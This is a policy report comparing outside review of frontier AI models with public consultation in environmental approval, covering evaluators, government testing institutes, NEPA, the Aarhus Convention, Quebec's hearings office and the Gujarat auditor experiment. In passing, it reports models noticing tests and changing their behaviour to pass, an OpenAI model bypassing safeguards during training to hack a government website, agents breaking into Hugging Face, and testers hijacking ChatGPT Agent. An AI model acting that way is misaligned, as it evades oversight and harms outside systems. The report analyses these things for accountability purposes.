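# Third-party participation in the review of frontier AI risks before training and release

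## How a frontier AI model is reviewed and who takes part

Third-party participation in frontier AI review means people outside an AI developer help judge whether one of its models is safe enough to train, use inside the company or release. A pre-deployment review assesses the risks of a frontier model before any one of these steps. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet achieved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the few companies that build them.

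Reviewers look for different kinds of risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists four: deliberate misuse, for example in a cyberattack; unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal; theft of the model or users' data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI.

The usual evidence in a review is an evaluation. An evaluator gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour such as lying, and a few examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a result holds outside the test setting. Evaluators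 also worry that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, still counts evaluation results among the best safety evidence the industry has. Anyone who relies on a review therefore relies heavily on the judgment of the people who designed the tests, which is a large part of why it matters who designs them.

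### From training run to release

A model begins as a plan for a training run, months of computation in which the developer fits the model to very large amounts of data. Companies already do internal checks and some risk assessment at the planning stage (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The relevant public document is the developer's safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out which risks the developer measures and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A safety framework covers successive models, though, and a developer normally publishes nothing about a particular run beforehand. Belfield proposes introducing government oversight of individual runs in steps. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually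 wait for a regulator's approval, as the operators of rocket launches do.

During the training run, the developer saves and tests checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. Outsiders sometimes test them too. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a nonprofit's questionnaire for AI companies, that its outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the practice to GPT-4. Outside review of the training process itself seems to be newer. In November 2026, some months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training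 runs, and the nonprofit METR will conduct two assessments around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a form of training by trial and reward). Results from this stage are internal at first, but the developer or the evaluator may publish some of them later.

The developer's own staff usually start to use the model next. Brundage and colleagues want outside review to cover this stage because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. Events in 2026 support their view. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions one case, in which an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. A review that began at launch could not have prevented this. The document best suited to this period is the risk report, a developer's argued account of how much risk its models and practices pose. Because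 the report covers practices as well as models, the developer need not wait for a launch to write it.

Public release is the most familiar review point. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that the developer routinely tests the model, fixes the problems it finds, tests again and then decides whether to release it. Outside evaluators tend to join late, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said they often get 10 to 14 days' notice. The developer often publishes a system card with the model to report its tests and safeguards, but NPR found that these cards can give little detail about how the developer reached the results. Some evaluators also publish their full reports on their websites.

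Review can continue after release. In the summer of 2025, US government testers had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They used it to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product once it was public. They found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the fix took one business day. This differs from environmental approval, because a company can patch an online product after launch but cannot patch a dam in the same way. However, a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall them.

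### Proponent, assessor and decision-maker

Any review of this sort involves three roles. The proponent wants to build or release something, the assessor studies the risks, and the decision-maker decides whether the project goes ahead.

A company that wants to open a quarry, known as the proponent, typically chooses and pays consultants to write an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of the project's likely effects on its surroundings. A public authority, not the company, then decides whether to approve the quarry.

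An AI developer normally both proposes and approves the release of its own model, so any outside assessor reports to a company that has already spent a great deal of money expecting to release it. Britain has a government body, now called the AI Security Institute, that tests frontier models. It is not a regulator, and the release decision stays with the developer, as the trade association techUK (2024) noted in a summary of the institute's approach. The institute itself has described the companies as "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". In the United States, President Trump asked leading AI companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing", as quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). NPR reported at about the same time that no law yet obliged developers to bring in outside evaluators.

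Public authorities do sometimes decide on a model's release, and this may become more common. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. But it's hard to treat this as the AI equivalent of a quarry permit, because an applicant for a quarry can look up the procedure. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and still hadn't published it the following month.

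### What counts as a third party

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, classifies assessors by their ties to the developer. In first-party assessment, the developer tests its own model, and in second-party assessment, a contractor does. The report defines third-party assessment strictly, as assessment by people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. It credits this kind of assessment with three strengths: scale, because thousands of people are willing to look for flaws; diversity, because those people differ from the developer's staff and notice other things; and independence.

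On this reading, much of what the industry calls third-party testing is second-party testing. A small team of contracted specialists may well be more skilled than a crowd of volunteers, and it can test models that the crowd can't access. But it lacks the crowd's scale, and its independence depends on what the contract allows.

Hardly anyone uses "third party" in the strict sense. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, which tested its models before release, were "independent third party labs". The AI Security Institute counts governments among third parties. Brundage and colleagues call for "third-party" audits, though the audited company usually pays for them, which they treat as an open problem. Below, "third party" therefore has its broad, everyday meaning of any assessor outside the developer. "Commissioned assessment" is the narrower term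 for cases where the developer chooses, briefs or pays the assessor.

METR told NPR that it takes no payment from AI companies, except that it can use their products without paying the full computing cost. But it needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, and it has acknowledged that this work gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

### Four kinds of outsider

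A commissioned evaluator can test a model before its public release, on terms it negotiates with the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that these terms are typically set in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Associated Press noted that the big companies are also free to limit evaluators' access or dispense with their evaluations. Evaluators work most closely with a developer in embedded assessment, where outsiders work inside the company, as staff of the consulting firm Accenture are to do at Anthropic under a September 2026 arrangement. Auditors, unlike evaluators, check a developer against a stated standard, law or published framework. They will probably become more prominent soon, because six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire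 an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Government testing institutes can test unreleased models with the developer's consent. They can advise the developer but not overrule it. Two of these institutes are most relevant to this report.

The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. The government also moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, in a reorganisation set out in the department's *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, with a further £120 million promised in October 2026, and it tests leading models before and after launch. From May to August 2025, for example, AISI's testers worked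 with OpenAI, attacking prototypes of the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again, filing more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in all. AISI itself judged that the safeguards ended up substantially stronger.

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "CAISI" below refers to the body under either name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten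 national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is much weaker than its British counterpart, AISI. The Associated Press reported that CAISI was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Both institutes depend on goodwill for access, and AISI needs it from both the developers and the US government. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure. AISI wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The policy changed in October. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported the British AI minister's announcement that AISI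 was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country that depends on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Researchers whom the developer has not invited can test whatever the public can use, but Bommasani and colleagues found that developers' terms of service frequently prohibit safety research. A researcher who exposes a flaw therefore risks a ban or even legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, the kind of legal protection that independent cybersecurity testers already have. Even with that protection, uninvited researchers would usually start testing after the release, when they could no longer affect the decision to release but could still get flaws fixed.

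The affected public can read what the developer chooses to publish and complain about it, but has no recognised place in the review. This is odd because, as Bommasani and colleagues note in passing, citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify the harm a technology does. Brundage and colleagues describe outsiders in general, from users to policymakers, as bearing the results of systems they can do little to scrutinise or contest.

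### Questions for the comparison

In environmental approval as in AI, the party that wants the project commissions the study of its risks. So a comparison of the two has to look past that shared feature, at what surrounds the study:

- Who pays the assessor, and what does the assessor lose by reaching an unwelcome conclusion?
- Who sees the evidence? For a model this could mean anything from the finished product to the training data and the staff who built it.
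- Who may publish the findings, and may the developer remove passages first?
- Who may object, and does the chance come before the decision or only afterwards?
- Who must answer an objection, with reasons that others can check?

Amos Toh, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety testing are "of immense public consequence." He said officials and companies should explain these decisions publicly but currently do not.

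## Public consultation in environmental approval

In environmental approval, public consultation lets people outside the company and the deciding authority comment on the environmental impact assessment (EIA) or add to it. The United States introduced the EIA procedure with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. Most countries now have some version of the procedure, but they differ considerably in what they offer the public. The American version has offered much less since 2025.

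### The law in the United States and Europe

The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA) binds federal agencies rather than companies. Under the act, as amended through July 2025, an agency that plans a "major Federal action" with significant environmental effects must first issue an environmental impact statement (EIS). The EIS must cover the project's foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harm, a reasonable range of alternatives (including doing nothing) and any federal resources it would irreversibly commit. Granting a permit to a private company can count as a federal action, so the law applies to many mines and pipelines. It does not apply to private projects with almost no federal funding or involvement. An AI company needs no federal permit to release a model, so a release does not trigger a NEPA review.

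Courts describe the agency's duty as taking a "hard look" at the consequences, a phrase that comes from judges and does not appear in the Act. The agency may still approve a harmful project. It may decide, for example, that jobs matter more than wetlands, provided it has studied the wetlands and can explain its decision. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court's latest major ruling on the Act, Justice Kavanaugh (2025) called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". At best, then, a commenter can get the agency to study a problem, but cannot make the agency give it any particular weight.

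The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that European countries negotiated under the United Nations in 1998, gives the public broader rights to participate. The European Union and most European countries have joined it, but the United States and Canada have not. Article 6 covers a list of large projects such as mines, dams and power stations. The authority deciding on an application must tell the people concerned early and let them see the relevant information free of charge, apart from some confidential material. Participation has to begin while "all options are open". Members of the public may then submit any comments, information, analyses or opinions they consider relevant, in writing or at a hearing. The authority must take "due account" of the outcome and publish its decision with reasons. Article 9 adds a right to go to court. "Due account" is vague and gives nobody a veto. The requirement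 about open options is stricter, because an authority breaches it if it has already settled the matter before consulting the public.

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Directive, codified in 2011 and amended in 2014, turns these principles into a procedure. Under Article 5, the developer must provide an EIA report that includes measures to reduce harm, the reasonable alternatives the developer studied and a non-technical summary. Competent experts must prepare the report, and the authority must have, or be able to obtain, enough expertise to examine it. Article 6 requires the authority to inform the public early, both online and through notices, and to give the people concerned at least 30 days to comment on the report.

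In Europe, the proponent writes the environmental impact report and the authority checks it. US law originally made the responsible official issue the environmental impact statement, but agencies relied on contractors and applicants' data for decades. In 2023, Congress told agencies to set up procedures that allow a project's sponsor to prepare the whole statement under agency supervision. The agency must still evaluate the document independently and "take responsibility for the contents".

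Some commenters objected that letting applicants write their own environmental documents would invite bias and conflicts of interest. The Department of the Interior replied in its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that Congress had already resolved that concern by allowing the practice. As safeguards, the department requires applicants to hand over all supporting studies, certify that the material is complete and submit a statement of professional integrity. The American system has therefore moved closer to AI in who writes the documents, since AI developers write their own system cards and risk reports. But a federal agency must adopt the applicant's statement and answer for its errors, while an AI developer's document remains the developer's own.

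### A copper mine, step by step

Suppose a company wants to dig an open-pit copper mine on US federal land that an Interior Department bureau manages, and another plans a similar mine in an EU country.

Both projects start with screening, which determines whether they need a full study. In the EU, an open-cast mine of more than 25 hectares always needs one. For a smaller mine, the national authority decides case by case, normally within 90 days, and publishes its reasons. The American bureau chooses among three levels of review. Activities that normally have no significant effect fall under a "categorical exclusion" and need no study. If the effects are probably minor, or their size is unknown, the bureau prepares an environmental assessment of up to 75 pages. A large mine would need the full study, an EIS. The public has no guaranteed say in screening, even though the result determines whether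 the bureau must consult it later, because NEPA requires a request for comments only for projects that need an EIS.

Interior has also removed one way for a dispute to force a closer review. Its bureaus used to deny an exclusion where the environmental effects were "highly controversial". The department dropped that test because people often took it to cover any controversy about a project, and it considers its separate test for highly uncertain effects sufficient.

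Scoping comes next and settles what the study will cover. The bureau publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and asks for comments on alternatives, impacts and relevant studies. A resident could point out that a stream near the pit feeds the local wells. NEPA sets no minimum length for the comment period. European residents have a weaker guarantee of being heard at this step. The company may ask the authority for an opinion on the report's scope, and the authority must then consult other public bodies, but the directive does not require it to consult the public.

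The company or its consultants then do the fieldwork and draft the study. An American EIS can be up to 150 pages long, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, not counting citations and appendices. The bureau has two years to finish it. A company can shorten this to one year by paying a fee of 125% of the expected cost of preparing the EIS, or of supervising the work if the company writes it. If the bureau misses a deadline, the company can ask a court to set a new one. NEPA gives members of the public no comparable right, so they must challenge a review under general administrative law.

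The two systems now differ most once a draft exists. The European authority publishes the application and the report, and the people concerned have at least 30 days to respond, which is longer than the 10 to 14 days that outside evaluators of AI models often get. Until 2025, federal regulations in the United States guaranteed at least 45 days for comments on a draft EIS. Interior's bureaus no longer have to circulate a draft or invite comments on it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026). They must still release documents as the Freedom of Information Act requires. The resident can therefore tell the bureau what to study, but may have no chance to dispute the study's findings about the wells before the bureau decides.

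The old American regulations also required the agency to respond to comments in the final EIS by changing the alternatives, improving the analysis, correcting facts or explaining why a comment needed no further response. The Act itself contains no such duty towards the public. An EU authority must publish a summary of the consultation's results with its decision, and explain there how it dealt with them. This kind of duty matters because a resident who sees a poor answer can show it to a journalist, a politician or a judge.

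The American bureau weighs the study against its other aims when deciding whether to approve the mine. The European authority must give a reasoned conclusion on the mine's significant effects and list any conditions it attaches to its consent. Both can refuse the mine if their other laws allow it, but opposition from most commenters does not oblige them to.

After approval, EU countries must ensure that the developer carries out the promised protective measures, and must arrange for monitoring of significant harm. NEPA is weaker here as well, because it gives a bureau no authority of its own to impose such measures. As a partial exception, if a bureau concludes that protective measures will keep a project's effects below the level that calls for an EIS, Interior's handbook instructs it to name the measures and the mechanism that will ensure them.

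### Quebec's public hearings office

In the procedures above, the authority that makes the decision normally also runs the consultation. An official who already favours the mine may then choose the venue, chair the meeting and summarise the objections. Quebec gives these tasks to a separate public body, the Bureau d'audiences publiques sur l'environnement (BAPE), which the province created in 1978.

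Under the version of the procedure that took effect in 2018, the company first notifies the environment ministry of its project, and the public has 30 days to suggest issues for the study. The company writes the study and the ministry checks that it is complete. BAPE then runs a 30-day information period, during which any person, group or municipality may ask for a public hearing. If the minister orders one, BAPE appoints a commission of inquiry, which can summon witnesses and demand documents.

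The hearing has two parts. In the first, members of the public question the company and government experts, and the commissioners press for fuller answers. About three weeks later, after people have had time to consider the answers, the public returns to present opinions and written briefs. The commission normally reports to the minister within four months of starting work. The minister must publish the report soon afterward, and the provincial cabinet makes the decision.

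At a public hearing held by Quebec's Bureau d'audiences publiques sur l'environnement (BAPE), members of the public can question a project's proponent, and the commissioners can insist on an answer. Frontier AI review has no equivalent, and the public seldom learns what evaluators ask developers.

BAPE only advises, though, so its influence depends on the government's willingness to listen. In 2021 one of its commissions examined Énergie Saguenay, a proposed plant for liquefying natural gas, and received more than 2,500 briefs. The commission concluded that the project's risks outweighed its advantages, and the government refused the plant a few months later. It's hard to say how much the hearing influenced the refusal, since an important investor had already withdrawn.

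The government also controls which projects reach BAPE. In 2023 it raised the output above which a battery factory needs the full procedure, and the factory planned by the Swedish company Northvolt fell just under the new limit. Critics accused the government of tailoring the rule to the company, which the government denied. An independent hearings office is of little use to people affected by a project it never reviews. The same would be true of an AI review if the developer, or a ministry friendly to it, could decide which models counted as risky.

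### Seven County and the end of common US rules

The Supreme Court case that weakened NEPA concerned a proposed 88-mile railway connecting Utah's oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national rail network. In 2020 a group of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, to approve the line. The Board issued a draft EIS that October, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. It published a final EIS of over 3,600 pages in August 2021 and approved the line that December.

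A Colorado county and several environmental organisations sued. The environmental impact statement had mentioned that the railway could lead to more oil drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but had not fully analysed either. In 2023, a federal appeals court agreed that the statement should have done so and cancelled the approval. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 on 29 May 2025, with Justice Gorsuch not participating (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*).

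Kavanaugh wrote that courts must defer to an agency's choices about the length, depth and detail of a study, as long as these fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". An agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells and refineries, even if it can foresee that the project it is reviewing will encourage them. A court that finds a flaw in an EIS should not automatically cancel the approval, unless there is reason to believe that a fuller study might have led the agency to refuse. The three liberal justices agreed with the outcome but not with the broad reasoning. They thought the Board could leave out the oil's effects because it had no power to reject the railway over them.

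The ruling about separate projects would cause a serious problem if it were applied to AI review. Like refining the oil, a cyberattack that a customer carries out with a released model is done by someone else, yet such misuse is among the main things reviewers look for. A law on AI review would have to state explicitly that these effects count, or developers could argue for years that they don't.

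Robert Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a response for the *George Washington Law Review*, mocked the Supreme Court for discovering "all of a sudden" that deference to agencies was a bedrock principle. A year before its decision, the Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what a statute means. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that judges decide what a statute means, whereas the agency decides how much detail a study needs because that is a factual matter.

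An article from the libertarian Cato Institute, also titled *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, welcomes the decision. It blames certain lower courts for turning a purely procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure projects. It adds that the Supreme Court had never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge, so the change will mostly affect the lower courts, where environmental groups used to win.

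The White House had meanwhile removed the detailed rules that all agencies shared. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a small office that advises the president, had maintained binding regulations under NEPA since 1978, relying on an order from President Carter. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. CEQ concluded in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that it had no authority to keep its rules without the order. The rules' removal took effect in April 2025, and CEQ confirmed it on 8 January 2026.

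By then more than a dozen departments and agencies had written new procedures. CEQ gives them guidance and a template, but people must now check the relevant agency's procedures to learn what rights they have in a particular case. Interior finished its version in February 2026. According to E&E News' *Interior claws back NEPA regs*, the department rescinded more than 80% of its earlier NEPA regulations and moved most of them into a handbook. Interior had said it wanted to be able to change its procedures more quickly. This is convenient for officials but disadvantages the public, because a department can rewrite a handbook without the formal process usually needed to change regulations.

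The Department of the Interior holds that Congress required public comment only at the notice of intent. It reasons that people who live on or near the land may know things about it that nobody else does, and that the agency needs those facts before it starts the study. The department requires no comment period for the shorter environmental assessments. It says its bureaus may still ask for comments at other times and have done so in several reviews since the rules changed.

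Voluntary consultation has the same weakness as voluntary AI testing, because the people who offer it can skip it when they expect awkward objections. But they may not always want to skip it. WilmerHale advises project sponsors to think strategically about public involvement, since it can help them understand the objections they are likely to face.

### What consultation costs and achieves

Researchers know more about the cost of environmental review than about its benefits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in *Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses* (2014) that most agencies did not routinely track what their reviews cost, and that information on benefits was largely qualitative. The Energy Department did track what it paid contractors. Between 2003 and 2012, its median payment for an environmental impact statement was $1.4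 million, and its average was $6.6 million because a few cost far more than the rest.

CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines* (2020) measured the time from the notice of intent to the decision for 1,276 statements from 2010 to 2018. The average was four and a half years and the median three and a half. The 45-day comment period that the law then guaranteed is under 4% of that median, though reading thousands of comments and redoing an analysis takes longer than collecting them. The figures show that a full review is slow, but they don't separate the time spent on comments from fieldwork, disputes between agencies or waiting for an applicant's data, so they can't be used to estimate how much faster a review would be without public comment.

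Most reviews are much shorter. *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues, 2020) examined 33,976 Forest Service decisions made between 2005 and 2018. Categorical exclusions covered 82.3% of these projects, and only 1.9% went through an environmental impact statement. The median review took 131 days. Defenders of NEPA can fairly cite these figures against the claim that it holds up everything the government does, but a company whose mine needs an environmental impact statement can still face a long review.

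Litigation is also concentrated in the largest projects. Bennon and Wilson's *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2023) covers 355 major projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018. Before construction began, opponents sued over 28% of those that needed an environmental impact statement. The share was almost two thirds for solar projects, which is evidence against the assumption that environmental lawsuits mainly stop fossil fuel projects.

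An older federal overview, ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, describes agencies as frequently losing NEPA suits, after which a court would stop the project until the agency complied. But agencies won about 80% of the 387 more recent appeals, from 2013 to 2022, that Chiappa, Nordhaus and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting. On average, the appeals ended 4.2 years after the contested review was published.

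Critics take the agencies' win rate as evidence that most suits lack merit and serve mainly to delay. A defender can answer that agencies win because the prospect of a lawsuit makes them careful. The win rate is consistent with both explanations. It also doesn't show whether fear of losing in court leads agencies to write far longer studies than anyone needs, which matters a great deal to the critics. The Council on Environmental Quality cites the Supreme Court's concern about this effect, and the railway's 3,600 pages make it look plausible.

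The railway also shows why consultation should be distinguished from litigation. The Board took about ten months to go from its draft EIS to the final one, including the meetings and comments. The lawsuit then kept the project in doubt for almost three and a half years after the approval, and construction had still not begun when the Supreme Court ruled. This is only one case, but it suggests that the right to sue, rather than the right to comment, may be the main source of delay in such disputes. A consultation on AI models could in principle grant the right to comment without the right to sue, though a right to comment that no court enforces may be easier to ignore.

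Another criticism is that the people who take part don't represent the wider public. The best evidence comes from local housing permits. For *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) coded the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns and matched the speakers to voter records. Older people, men, homeowners and long-standing residents were significantly more likely to speak, and the speakers overwhelmingly opposed new housing, much more so than the general public. Environmental hearings may attract different people, but they also favour those with free time and something nearby to protect. The range of participants is narrower still in court, where environmental and other nonprofit groups brought 72% of the appeals that Chiappa and colleagues reviewed, and ten organisations accounted for about a third of those groups' cases.

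Public consultation would be indefensible as a vote, because a few hundred self-selected people don't represent a country. But self-selection is not a fault if the purpose is to find out what the authority has missed. For that purpose, a retired hydrologist with strong feelings about the local wells is exactly the kind of person who should take part. The Interior Department's case for early comment rests on the same purpose.

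Counting how often comments change anything is harder, because a company can move a road or enlarge a buffer zone without saying why. The two recent rulemakings concerned regulations rather than projects, but they are useful evidence because both agencies set out their replies to comments in detail.

CEQ received about 108,385 submissions on the withdrawal of its regulations. Some 90,123 were form letters from organised campaigns, and CEQ counted only about 457 comments as unique. None of them altered the outcome, and none could have, because CEQ maintained that it had no legal power to keep the rules. It had also put the withdrawal into effect nine months before it published its replies. Critics called the opportunity to comment meaningless, and by CEQ's own reasoning they were right. The Aarhus Convention's requirement that the public be consulted while options are still open is meant to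 prevent this.

After many commenters asked the Interior Department to keep the procedures for involving other federal, state, local and tribal agencies in binding regulations, it moved them back there from the handbook. It also clarified the wording of a rule on exclusions in response to a request. It did not change its position on the larger complaint, that the public was losing its say on draft studies. The department accepted requests that made little difference to it but rejected the one that would have limited its freedom. The same could easily happen if an AI company invited comments on a model it had already trained and scheduled for release.

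## Independence when the developer pays the assessor

The proponent of a project usually chooses who writes its environmental study, although the people who comment on it volunteer. AI developers likewise choose most of the outsiders who review their models. How far to trust such an assessor depends on its independence from the developer, and an assessor can be independent in one respect but not another.

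### Five tests of independence

It helps to ask five questions about any assessor:

- Who selects it?
- Who pays it?
- Who decides what it examines, and for how long?
- Who can end the arrangement or refuse to renew it?
- Do the people doing the work own shares in the developer, or hope for a job there?

An assessor passes the first four tests if the answer is someone other than the developer, and the last if the answer is no. Pay may not be the worst problem, though it gets most of the attention, and three hypothetical examples of evaluators illustrate why.

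A regulator selected the testing firm Calder, wrote its brief and appointed it for three years, but the developer pays the fee. Calder therefore fails a test of independence based on who pays. The payment probably does little harm to Calder's independence, because the developer can neither reduce the fee nor dismiss the firm. Calder would be less independent if the developer also bought other services from it and could threaten to stop.

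Marsh is a nonprofit funded by donations, and it takes no money from the industry. A public body assigned it to the developer and it designs its own tests, but the developer can refuse to let it examine the next model. If Marsh's research depends on seeing unreleased models, it has more to lose from an unwelcome report than Calder does.

Orrin passes the first four tests because a public fund selects it, pays it, guarantees its term and lets its staff set the scope. But its best tester worked for the developer until last year and still owns shares in it. She will lose money if her findings delay a profitable release, though nobody has pressured her.

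### How payment can bias findings without fraud

The usual cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Bias can also enter the findings at every step of an ordinary commission, even when the people involved are honest.

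The threat to independence starts with the developer's choice of assessor. Suppose ten honest evaluators differ in how worrying they find the same evidence, and the developer hires the one whose past reports were the most reassuring. Nobody has altered a finding, but the public hears the mildest of ten opinions. If the opinions follow a normal curve, the mildest will on average be about one and a half standard deviations below the mean level of concern.

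The developer and the evaluator then agree on a brief. A developer will naturally ask about the risks it has worked on, since it knows how to describe them and expects good results. The evaluator answers truthfully, but the report omits any risk that neither side included in the brief.

Time and money also limit the work. An evaluator that finds no problem after a few tests can write much the same summary as one that finds none after hundreds. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

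When interpreting the results, an evaluator may have to decide whether a model that gave a false answer was deceptive or merely confused. An evaluator who has spent weeks with the developer's helpful staff may well accept their innocent explanation more readily than a stranger would, which is a bias even if the explanation is correct.

Before sending the report, the evaluator may also worry about losing the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry to CNBC (2026) as "Is my business going to dry up?" An evaluator with this worry can play down its worst finding without deleting it, by moving it from the summary to a page deep in the report.

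Over several years, these small choices help evaluators known for gentle reports win more work and hire more people, while strict evaluators shrink. Eventually, even a developer that wants a strict review may struggle to find someone to do it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different terms produce more honest assessments comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

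Since 1996, a court order had required the state's highly polluting plants to hire private environmental auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and plants that filed no report could be closed.

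Even so, the regulators, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Audit prices also indicated that some auditors were not taking all the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost around 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left 240 under the ordinary one.

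| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | By random assignment |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool raised for the study |
| Size of the fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | A random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

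Staff from independent engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, or back-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Late in the second year they also back-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

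Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, and they placed 73% of plants in the narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Auditors who invent a reading have reason to put it just under the limit, because it shows compliance without attracting attention. They seem to have invented such figures even for some very clean plants, presumably because measuring would have cost money.

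The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% and the average gap between reported and actual pollution by nearly 70%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors placed 39% of the reformed plants in the suspicious band for chimney particles, while back-checks found 14% there.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The Gujarat auditors became much more accurate when their employers and rewards changed. This is encouraging, because earlier research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

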